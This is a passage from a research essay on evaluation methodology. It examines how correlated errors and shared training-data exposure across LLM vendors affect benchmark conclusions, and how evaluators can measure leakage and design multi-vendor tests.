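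*LLMs as a Jury* (Liu, 2026) separated the effect of using a different model from the effect of using a different vendor. On a range of reasoning tests, the average error correlation was 0.68 for repeated answers from one model, 0.52 for three sizes of Qwen model, and 0.47 for models from four different families. Using different models from the same vendor therefore gave most of the reduction.

The formula puts these three studies on a common scale. The last column of the table shows the number of independent models equivalent to a panel of four at each correlation.

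| Study | Models compared | Error correlation | Value of a panel of four |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kohli | Same family | 0.44 | 1.7 |
| Kohli | Different families | 0.39 | 1.8 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | One model, different prompts | 0.53 | 1.5 |
| Scarinci and colleagues | Different families | 0.34 | 2.0 |
| Liu | One model, repeated answers | 0.68 | 1.3 |
| Liu | Same family, different sizes | 0.52 | 1.6 |
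| Liu | Different families | 0.47 | 1.7 |

In both studies that made the comparison, replacing four models from one family with four from different families added only about 0.1 of an independent model. A small gain in independence can still be useful. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, Liu found that the most common answer among four models from different families was right 70.0% of the time, compared with 43.3% for the most common of 32 answers from a single model. But finding correct answers is a different aim from ruling out prior knowledge.

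Using a model from a different family sometimes does not make the errors any less alike. In *Do More Roles or Larger Models Improve LLM Fact-Checking?*, Pavlíček, Kotyrba and colleagues (2026) gave several models the same evidence on 300 claims. They measured error consistency, which is 0 if two models are right and wrong together only as often as their accuracy predicts, and 1 if they fail on exactly the same claims. Error consistency was 0.52 between two Qwen models of different sizes, and 0.78 between the larger Qwen model and Google's Gemma. Those last two were right or wrong together on about 89% of claims, while their accuracy alone would predict about 50%. For comparison, error consistency was 0.83 between a single reading by the smaller Qwen model and a majority vote of five readings by the same model.

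Error consistency ranged from 0.28 to 0.78 across all the pairs of models from different families, so a difference in vendor was a poor guide to how alike two models were. Pavlíček and colleagues also tested a system in which one model proposes findings and another audits them. Replacing the larger Qwen model with Gemma as the auditor did not make the system's verdicts more independent of that Qwen model's own judgements.

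The highest correlations come from forecasting, but they are hard to interpret. Spiro (2026), in *The Oracle's Fingerprint*, asked GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini for probabilities on 568 forecasting questions whose outcomes were already known. The correlations between their errors ranged from 0.74 to 0.82, and Spiro concluded that the three models work like a single source with some noise.

Spiro defined an error as the forecast minus the outcome, where the outcome is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. Both models' errors on a question therefore include the same outcome, which makes them correlated even if the forecasts have nothing in common. Suppose half of the events happen, and two forecasters each pick a number at random between 0 and 1. The outcomes have a variance of 0.25 and the forecasts have a variance of 0.083, so

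correlation of errors = 0.25/(0.25 + 0.083) = 0.75

Real forecasts follow the outcomes to some extent, so this is not the right baseline for the three models. But it shows that a correlation of 0.75 is possible with no shared knowledge. It would be more informative to compare the forecasts separately for events that happened and events that did not.

### From shared errors to shared exposure

These results don't establish that the vendors trained on the same material. *The Digital Afterlife of Empires* (Fukui, 2026) reports 172 questions about the world's writing systems that models from four vendors all got wrong, and attributes the pattern to a shared training corpus. But the questions had yes-or-no answers, so all the models that got a question wrong gave the same answer. Also, 43.6% of the shared errors concerned whether a script was used for religion, where the models may have applied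 a broader definition than the database's.

Shared errors can also come from the questions. If one wrong option is especially tempting, models with nothing in common will often choose it. Suppose that on each HELM question, one wrong option attracts 75% of the errors and the other two attract 12.5% each. If two models both got a question wrong and their errors were independent, they would give the same wrong answer with probability 0.75² + 2 × 0.125², or 59%, almost exactly the observed rate. Kim and colleagues acknowledge that their measure treats all wrong answers alike, although some may be closer to the truth and some questions are harder. Tempting wrong options may also partly explain why accurate models agree more, since the mistakes they still make may be mostly on questions with such an option.

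A mistake in the answer key has a similar effect, because models that answer the question correctly are all marked wrong on it. If the key is wrong for 3 questions in 100, those questions could account for up to 3 of the 50 errors of a model that scores 50%, but up to 3 of the 10 errors of a model that scores 90%. As models improve, mistakes in the key make up a larger share of their errors, so the models look more alike.

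In the fact-checking study, the larger models shared a stricter standard than the annotators used. One claim named two men who were sentenced to eight months in prison for throwing bacon at a mosque. The evidence confirmed the prison sentence but did not name the men. The annotators and the smaller Qwen model accepted the claim, while the larger Qwen model and Gemma answered that there was not enough information. Their answer followed the prompt, which asked for evidence of the whole claim. The larger Qwen model gave that answer to 59 of the 105 claims that the annotators considered supported. This similarity between the models does not suggest that they had read the claims before.

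To estimate how much of the correlation between models' errors came from difficult items, Kohli grouped items by how much people disagreed about them, then shuffled each model's errors within each group. This kept the effect of difficulty and removed any other link between the models. The average correlation fell from 0.391 to 0.060. However, people's disagreement shows only which items people find hard. Some items may be easy for people but hard for all the models, and the method would count shared errors on those as a link between the models.

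People's errors were much less alike than models' errors. Kohli estimated that ten human annotators were worth 5.79 independent ones, which corresponds to an error correlation of about 0.08. But people make careless slips, which lower the correlation, and models set to give their most probable answer make fewer random errors. A fairer comparison would use people who had each read an item several times.

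When all nine models were wrong, 51% of the confusions involved answering "contradiction", although that was the right answer for only 16.5% of items. The models may have learned to use the word more broadly than the annotators did, possibly from training on the same public datasets or on ordinary web text.

The models may also have recalled the items, and the same data could help to test this. Kohli took the items from MNLI, a dataset that has been public since 2018 and has its own labels, but used the majority label from a later group of 100 annotators as the correct answer. Where the old and new labels differ, every model that has memorised the old label will give the same wrong answer. Checking whether the shared errors match the old labels would therefore give some evidence about shared exposure. A match would not prove it, since a model could arrive at the old label by its own reading,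 as the original annotators did.

Liu examined the questions that all the models on a panel got wrong in the same way. These made up 3.0% of GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions. The models had typically applied the same convention or rule of thumb, such as giving an answer in the unit that textbooks usually use. They could have learned this without seeing the question, but it is still shared prior knowledge that changing vendors would not remove. The preference for certain names in SILICA's naming game may be similar.

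On MMLU-Pro, whose questions have ten options, all four models gave the same wrong answer 14.3% of the time. Liu attributes this to the limited number of options. But four models choosing at random among nine wrong options would all pick the same one only once in 729 times on average, so some wrong options must have been more attractive than others, or the models must have had something else in common. The panel's most common answer was right on only 45.8% of the questions, which is surprisingly low for such strong models, so a fault in the prompts or the grading could have produced some of the shared errors.

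Models exposed to the same test questions may also share no errors as a result, because a model that has memorised the right answer does not make a mistake. Suppose two models each independently answer half of ordinary questions correctly. If 30 of every 100 questions then leak to both vendors, both models answer those 30 correctly. On the other 70, they agree on wrong answers no more often than before, so Kim and colleagues' measure would not change.

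The error correlation used by Kohli would change. Each model now gets 35% of all questions wrong, and both are wrong on 17.5%. The correlation rises from 0 to

(0.175 − 0.35²)/(0.35 × 0.65) = 0.23

But the correlation between errors would rise by exactly the same amount if the 30 questions had not leaked and were just very easy. It can be high even when no model has seen the test, so it is not an estimate of ρ, the correlation between exposures in the earlier calculation.

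### Measuring shared exposure

To measure shared exposure directly, a researcher would need to know which test items were in each model's training data. The correlation between two models' exposures would then be easy to calculate. None of the studies of shared errors had this information.

The Pile contains about 62% of LibriSpeech's evaluation sentences. If a second pretraining collection also contained 62%, the two would share about 38% of the sentences if they had acquired them independently, and all 62% if both had copied the same Gutenberg books. Searching Dolma or RedPajama for the sentences would show which case is closer to the truth.

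The same approach would work for games. A researcher could already list a hundred games and search the public training data of Pythia and OLMo for each game's rules and walkthroughs. If both collections contained the same games and lacked the same games, the two models' exposures would be highly correlated. The search would miss paraphrases and anything learned from another model's output. The result also might not hold for commercial vendors, which can license material or collect it themselves.

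Commercial vendors could provide the information without releasing their data. Each would search its training data for the same list of items and publish whether it found each one. Outsiders could then count the items that no vendor found. If there were more of these than expected from independent exposures, the vendors' exposures overlapped. Readers would have to trust each vendor's search, and the vendors would need to agree on what counts as a match.

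Without that information, an evaluator can compare error correlations on older items with those on items written after every model's cut-off date. If the new items are equally hard but their correlation is much lower, exposure probably contributed to the correlation on the old ones. Spiro tried something similar by removing 154 questions that all three models had answered correctly with more than 95% confidence, on the theory that they had seen the outcomes. The average correlation hardly changed, from 0.77 to 0.78. But this filter would also remove questions that were simply easy and keep questions whose outcome only one or two of the models had seen. The shared outcome also affects both figures. Selecting questions by date, as Douven did, would avoid the filter's problems.

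Knowing which items a model has seen would still not show how much it gained from them. Tseng and colleagues found that the Pythia models gave slightly higher probabilities to LibriSpeech sentences that were in the Pile than to those that were not. Simple word-sequence models trained on neither group did the same, so the sentences in the Pile were probably just more predictable. The researchers then trained pairs of models with and without some of the books that LibriSpeech draws on. The models trained with the books gave higher probabilities to the leaked sentences, and the effect was largest in the biggest model. When the researchers built speech recognisers from these models, the leak made little difference to the error rates.

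## Evaluations that use several vendors

Evaluators can rarely find out how much of their test appears in more than one vendor's training data, so they must judge how much a second or third vendor adds without knowing this overlap. Most published studies that test models from several vendors do so for reasons other than prior knowledge.

### What researchers expect from several vendors

Cai and colleagues make the most direct claim, saying they tested game quests with several vendors' models to depend less on any one source of prior knowledge. However, their main results in all four games come from GPT-4o alone, and they did not compare vendors in Minecraft, where prior knowledge is more likely to matter. *Agents in the Sandbox*, the study that reproduces Minecraft crashes, warns that its results may be inflated because models were probably trained on a lot of text about such a popular game.

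All five models completed every quest in Overcooked Plus, but much of this agreement also came from the software around the models. When Cai and colleagues removed the component that records explored states and reuses successful stretches of play, GPT-4o completed 46.1% of its runs, GPT-4o-mini 5.6%, and the other three models between 26% and 28%. If every model scores 100%, the evaluator cannot tell whether training data gave one of them an advantage.

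Other researchers choose the number of vendors for breadth and deal with leakage separately. *EXPEREPAIR* (2025), which describes a software repair system, tested four models from three vendors. To reduce leakage, it used a newer test instead of a long-standing public one, but the newer test is safer only for models whose training data end before it appeared. *A Systematic Approach to Predict the Impact of Cybersecurity Vulnerabilities Using LLMs* (2025) used two models and a dataset released after both models' cut-off dates, but notes that some examples may have been online earlier.

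*Assessing the Capability of LLMs in Solving POSCOMP Questions* (2025) gave four models questions from a computer science exam, then reworded a few of them. ChatGPT-4 and Gemini still answered all the reworded questions correctly. The paper acknowledges that this does not rule out the possibility that the models saw the questions in pretraining. A model can still give a memorised answer when a question is reworded, as happened in LeakScale.

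Motger, Miaschi and colleagues (2026), in *Predicting LLM Performance from Prompt Linguistic Features*, tested each of five open models from five developers for recall of 625 software requirements from a public dataset. They gave each model the first half of a requirement and compared its continuation with the real second half. On a scale where 1 means the same set of words, the average similarity was between 0.105 and 0.165, which they took as no strong evidence of recall. But an average can hide a few memorised items. If a model reproduced 5% of the requirements perfectly and scored 0.10 on the rest, its average would be 0.145. Counting near-exact matches would reveal those items.

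### Public solutions in security tests

In a capture-the-flag challenge, a player breaks into a computer prepared for the purpose and looks for a hidden piece of text, the flag. *Do Agents Dream of Root Shells?* (Al-Kaswan, Plotnikov and colleagues, 2026) tested ten models from ten providers on ten such challenges, with partial credit for intermediate steps such as finding a password. On average, OpenAI's GPT-5.1 Codex Max completed 35% of the steps and NVIDIA's Nemotron-3 Nano 5%.

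Even with models from ten providers, Al-Kaswan and colleagues list leaked challenges and solutions as a threat they cannot rule out. They rely on the variety of models only to make the results more general. Their caution is justified, because every vendor could have collected the answers. They accepted a challenge only if someone had published a solution, since they needed the solution to define the intermediate steps. They removed known solutions from the agents' web searches, but a model could still recall a solution from pretraining.

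The models did best on challenges that followed a common sequence, in which the player breaks in through a website and then gains administrator rights. Al-Kaswan and colleagues conclude that current agents handle common methods better than unusual ones. Pretraining on published solutions to many similar challenges could produce the same pattern even if these ten had never leaked. Because the scores were low, exposure cannot have added more than 35 points to the best model's average.

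Some of the ten providers may also not have developed their models independently. The panel included models from Google and Writer, and Kim and colleagues had found that older models from those two companies gave the same answer to almost every question that both got wrong. This is a reason to check whether the newer models are related, though it isn't evidence that they are.

*Big Enough to Break Out* (2026), a smaller comparison, had the same problem because it tested agents running on Kimi and Claude against practice machines with public walkthroughs. It kept transcripts and recorded which subtasks each agent completed, but acknowledges that these cannot show whether a successful action came from reasoning or recall. Using a second vendor could not settle this either. The software around the two models also differed, so the study does not attribute the gap in their results to the models.

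### Testing for leakage in *Chasing Shadows*

In *Chasing Shadows*, Evertz, Risse and colleagues (2025) reviewed 72 papers on language models and security. They judged that leakage affected or probably affected 47 of them, and only 10 of those 47 discussed it. They then measured the effect of a deliberate leak and looked for signs of leakage in vendors' models.

For the deliberate leak, they trained a small code model, CodeT5+, to recognise functions with security flaws. They used three public datasets and held back 20% of each as a test set. For each dataset, they trained one clean model and five others whose training data also included 20%, 40%, 60%, 80% or 100% of the test set. They measured performance with the F1 score, which runs from 0 to 1 and falls if a model misses flaws or raises false alarms. Leaking 20% of the test set raised the score by 0.08 to 0.11, and the gain grew almost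 in proportion to the share leaked. The models trained on the leaked items ten times during fine-tuning, so the experiment did not measure the effect of a single appearance in pretraining.

Evertz and colleagues then tested seven finished models for recall of PrimeVul, one of the three datasets. PrimeVul consists of real flaws from public software projects. They counted four models as proprietary: OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo and GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Haiku, and DeepSeek-V3. The three open models were Meta's Llama 3 8B and two Qwen models from Alibaba. Each model had to complete 100 commit messages, the notes that programmers attach to code changes, and then 100 functions, given the first half of each.

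No model from any of the five vendors completed a single message or function, even when the researchers accepted a 75% overlap in words. They thought OpenAI's later training might be suppressing recall, so they fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on 1,000 commit messages, but it still reproduced none. They also found no pages from the projects in the web-crawl snapshots listed in OpenAI's paper on GPT-3. But that 2020 paper predates all seven models, and vendors can collect code directly from hosting sites.

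Evertz and colleagues regard this as strong evidence that leakage is unlikely in this case. The result is good evidence against widespread word-for-word recall, but a model may have trained on a function without being able to recite it. If the vendors drew on similar sources, the seven negative results are weaker evidence than seven independent results would be.

### A model with searchable training data

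*VulKey* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that repairs security flaws using StarCoder, an open code model whose developers provide a tool for searching its training data. The researchers searched that data and found that it overlapped with 13 of the 435 PrimeVul test samples. The system correctly repaired 2 of those 13.

Its success rate on the whole test was 31.5%, or 137 repairs. It repaired 135 of the 422 samples with no detected overlap, or 32.0%, so leaving out the overlapping samples would raise its score by half a percentage point. At that rate, it would be expected to repair about 4 of the 13 overlapping samples. It repaired 2, and chance alone would produce 2 or fewer about one time in six. The overlap evidently did not inflate the result by much.

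The search also helps interpret the negative results in *Chasing Shadows*. Suppose a vendor's data contained 3% of PrimeVul's functions, as StarCoder's did, and the model could recite a quarter of those. The chance that it would complete none of 100 randomly chosen functions is 0.9925¹⁰⁰, or 47%, so the recall test would miss this much exposure about half the time.

Searching the training data can still miss rewritten code. Li and colleagues also do not make clear whether they searched for the repaired functions as well as the flawed ones. The repaired function is the answer to the test, and a project's current code usually contains it. Searching StarCoder's data also cannot show what GPT-5 and GPT-4.1, which the study included for comparison, were trained on.

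Readers need less information about leakage to interpret the study's main comparison. StarCoder repaired 23.9% of the samples after ordinary fine-tuning and 31.5% when it also received hints about the type of repair. The same model produced both results, so anything it had memorised was available each time. Leakage could explain the difference only if the hints helped the model recall a repair.

When training data is searchable, an evaluator can also score test items that appear in it separately from those that don't. Godey and colleagues, who built the Gaperon models, found that the open model OLMo-2-1B scored 4.3 points higher on test samples with exact matches in its training data. As in the LibriSpeech study, the matched samples may simply have been easier.

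### Comparing vendors on two versions

None of these studies combined models from several vendors, a changed version of a game, and a model whose training data anyone can search. An example with invented scores out of 100 shows what each adds. In it, an evaluator gives four vendors' models the canonical version of a game and a changed version in which recall no longer helps.

| Vendor | Canonical version | Changed version | Gap |
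|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80 | 55 | 25 |
| B | 78 | 54 | 24 |
| C | 82 | 58 | 24 |
| D | 60 | 58 | 2 |
| Average | 75 | 56.25 | 18.75 |

Models A, B and C lose 24 or 25 points on the changed version, while D loses only 2. This suggests that the training data of A, B and C included material about the canonical game and D's did not. An evaluator who used only the canonical version would miss this and report an average of 75. The result would look well replicated, since A, B and C scored within four points of each other on that version.

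As in the earlier formula, each gap is the benefit of exposure plus the extra difficulty of the changed version. If D was not exposed and the change is equally hard for every model, the extra difficulty is 2 points and exposure added 23, 22 and 22 points to the other three scores. Subtracting these amounts gives canonical scores of 57, 56, 60 and 60, which average 58.25 and move D from last place to joint first.

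The reliability of these figures depends on the number of test items. With 100 separate items in each version, the 23-point difference between A's gap and D's has a standard error of about 9.4 points, which falls to 4.7 with 400 items. In either case, the one-point differences between A, B and C would be well within sampling error.

There are other possible explanations besides shared exposure. The changed version may distinguish poorly between strong and weak players. If just over half its items are easy and the rest are nearly impossible, every model will score in the fifties. A, B and C could then still be better players than D, as their canonical scores suggest. The new wording may also confuse those three models for a reason unrelated to the game, such as similar fine-tuning.

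The unusual result may instead come from D, which could have refused to play parts of the canonical version or answered in a format that the scoring program could not read. If correcting this raised D's score from 60 to 80, its gap would be 22 and the contrast with the other vendors would disappear.

D may also have memorised the game in a way that still helps it after the change. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) found that five of six models recalled the wording of test questions and did worse when that wording changed. It distinguishes this from "distributed" memorisation, which only new material, not paraphrasing, can reveal. A small gap is therefore weak evidence that a model has not seen the game.

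The most useful additional test is a new, unpublished game of the same type, described in ordinary wording and about as hard for people as the canonical one. It cannot have appeared in any model's training data, and the main explanations predict different scores on it.

| Explanation | Additional check | Expected result |
|---|---|---|
| A, B and C recall the canonical game | New game | All four models score near 60 |
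| A, B and C are better at this type of game | New game | A, B and C score near 80 and D near 60 |
| The changed wording confuses A, B and C | New game in ordinary and changed wording | A, B and C do worse in the changed wording |
| D refused or used an unreadable format | Read D's replies and score them again | D's canonical score rises |
| D's knowledge of the game survives the change | New game | D scores well below 58 |

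If A, B and C stay ahead on the new game, they may have greater general ability or more practice at that type of game. Testing the same ability with a different type of game would help distinguish these explanations. The kinds of mistakes they make in the changed version would also help show whether they are relying on recall, as in the example of the moved key.

A fifth model with searchable training data would show whether D is a reasonable guide to how much harder the changed version is. Suppose a search finds no trace of the game and the model scores 57 on the canonical version and 55 on the changed one. The estimate of 2 points for the extra difficulty would then rest on two models instead of one. If the model instead scored 57 and 33, its score would have dropped 24 points without prior exposure to the game. Difficulty alone could then explain the results of A, B and C, and the evaluator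 would have to explain why D's score dropped only 2 points.

### Choosing models and reporting results

Adding a vendor is most useful when its model was trained on different data from the models already in the test. Evaluators should therefore avoid pairs in which one model started from the other's weights or was trained on its output. *LessLeak-Bench* (2025), which examined leakage in 83 software engineering tests, warns that text generated by a stronger model can carry leaked items into another model's training data. Al-Lawati, Lucas and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Benchmark Datasets Should Be Contamination-Resistant*, describe a similar risk from datasets that include items from older tests.

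Models with separate lineages may still share training data. *Alignment Whack-a-Mole* (2026) found that models from three providers had memorised largely the same texts. Godey and colleagues found that some filters designed to keep high-quality text raised the proportion of leaked test samples, so vendors using similar filters might all include more of the same test in their training data.

Cut-off dates are easier to compare than training data. Choosing models with cut-off dates before and after a game's release helps an evaluator estimate the effect of exposure to the game, although the newer model may also be more capable.

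An evaluation that aims to prevent exposure rather than measure it should use test material newer than every model's training data. *When AI Navigates the Fog of War* (2026) used a geopolitical crisis that unfolded after the cut-off dates of all the models it tested, and limited each question to information available at a particular point in the crisis. This protects against direct leaks for every vendor's models, though they may still know about similar crises.

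Evaluators have to rely on vendors for models' training cut-off dates. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* (2025) points out that outsiders cannot necessarily verify them. *SoundnessBench* (2026), which tests whether models can tell sound research proposals from weak ones, limits its separate analysis of recent conference submissions to models with documented cut-off dates before September 2025. It claims only that this reduces the risk of contamination.

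The report should name the exact version of each model, because versions sold under similar names can behave differently. Evertz and colleagues tested three versions of GPT-4 on detecting hate speech, and the versions detected 82%, 41% and 62% of the hateful posts. If a study reported only "GPT-4", readers could not tell which result to expect or which cut-off date applied.

Results for each model also show how much models from the same vendor differ, which an average would hide. *LLM-Metrics* (2026) tested whether models' memory of research papers could predict the papers' impact, using models from six vendors. Correlations were between 0.15 and 0.18 for Meta's four Llama 3 models, which ranged from 1 billion to 70 billion parameters, but varied much more within Alibaba's Qwen2.5 family. One model might therefore represent the Llama 3 family reasonably well, but not the Qwen2.5 family. *LLM-Metrics*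 suggests that differences in training data may explain the contrast between vendors, but its experiments could not establish this.

The evaluator should also repeat the analysis with each vendor left out in turn, to check whether the result depends on any one of them. In the invented example, the canonical average is 73.3 without A, 74 without B, 72.7 without C and 80 without D. The average looks fairly stable, but exposure may have inflated three of the four scores, and this check cannot detect inflation that several vendors share.

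The same exercise is more informative for the conclusion about exposure. Removing any one of A, B or C still leaves a large contrast between D and the remaining models. Removing D leaves three almost equal gaps, and the scores cannot be used to separate exposure from difficulty. The evaluator should report that the conclusion depends on D. If two vendors' models share a lineage, the evaluator should remove them together.

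In a clear report, the evaluator would therefore state that three vendors' models scored about 80 on the canonical game and lost about 24 points after the change, while a fourth vendor's scored about 60 on both versions. The evaluator would also list any additional checks. Baltes and colleagues recommend this openness in their guidelines for software engineering research because it shows readers which threats a study has dealt with and which remain.

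### Costs, and the case for one well-understood model

Running more models can be cheap compared with preparing the test. Al-Kaswan and colleagues put the cost of running their ten models on all ten challenges at about $70 in April 2026, after spending about $450 during development. They kept the cost down by excluding models above a price limit.

Human work costs more. To check their automatic scoring, Al-Kaswan and colleagues had two people grade each of 60 records of play. A record often took a grader several hours at first, and just under an hour with practice. Changing a challenge would also require a new list of intermediate steps, because the published solution would no longer apply. Keeping the new material private or replacing it regularly adds to the expense. Al-Lawati and colleagues note that frequent changes also make models difficult to compare over time.

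With a fixed budget, adding vendors leaves fewer trials for each. Suppose an evaluator can run 1,200 games. With four vendors and two versions of the game, each combination gets 150 games. If models win about 60% of the time, the difference in win rate between the two versions has a standard error of 5.7 percentage points for each vendor. Running all 1,200 games on one model would reduce this to 2.8 points. The evaluator could instead test that model on eight versions with 150 games each, enough to test wording, rules and difficulty separately.

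Some studies use only one vendor or one model. *LLMs and Fuzzing in Tandem* (2025) used only OpenAI's models but wrote all its test programs from scratch and kept them in private repositories. It acknowledges that other vendors' models might do much better or worse. *Critical Confabulation* (2025) used only OLMo-2, whose training data are public, for its main experiments. It checked every sentence of its unpublished source material against the entire training set, which would have been impossible with a commercial model.

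Using a single open model also makes a study easier to repeat, since vendors can withdraw or replace commercial models. *Adding LLMs to the psycholinguistic norming toolbox* recommends fully open models where possible, partly for this reason. One well-understood model can be enough to support a claim that at least one model can do something, or a claim about how changing a rule affects that model's behaviour.

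Results from the open model alone are not enough to support a claim about commercial products or about how vendors differ. An evaluator making such a claim could first use the open model to develop the changed versions and measure their difficulty, then run the most informative ones on each product. This limits the number of expensive combinations of version and product, and it gives the evaluator at least one set of results from a model whose training data anyone can search.
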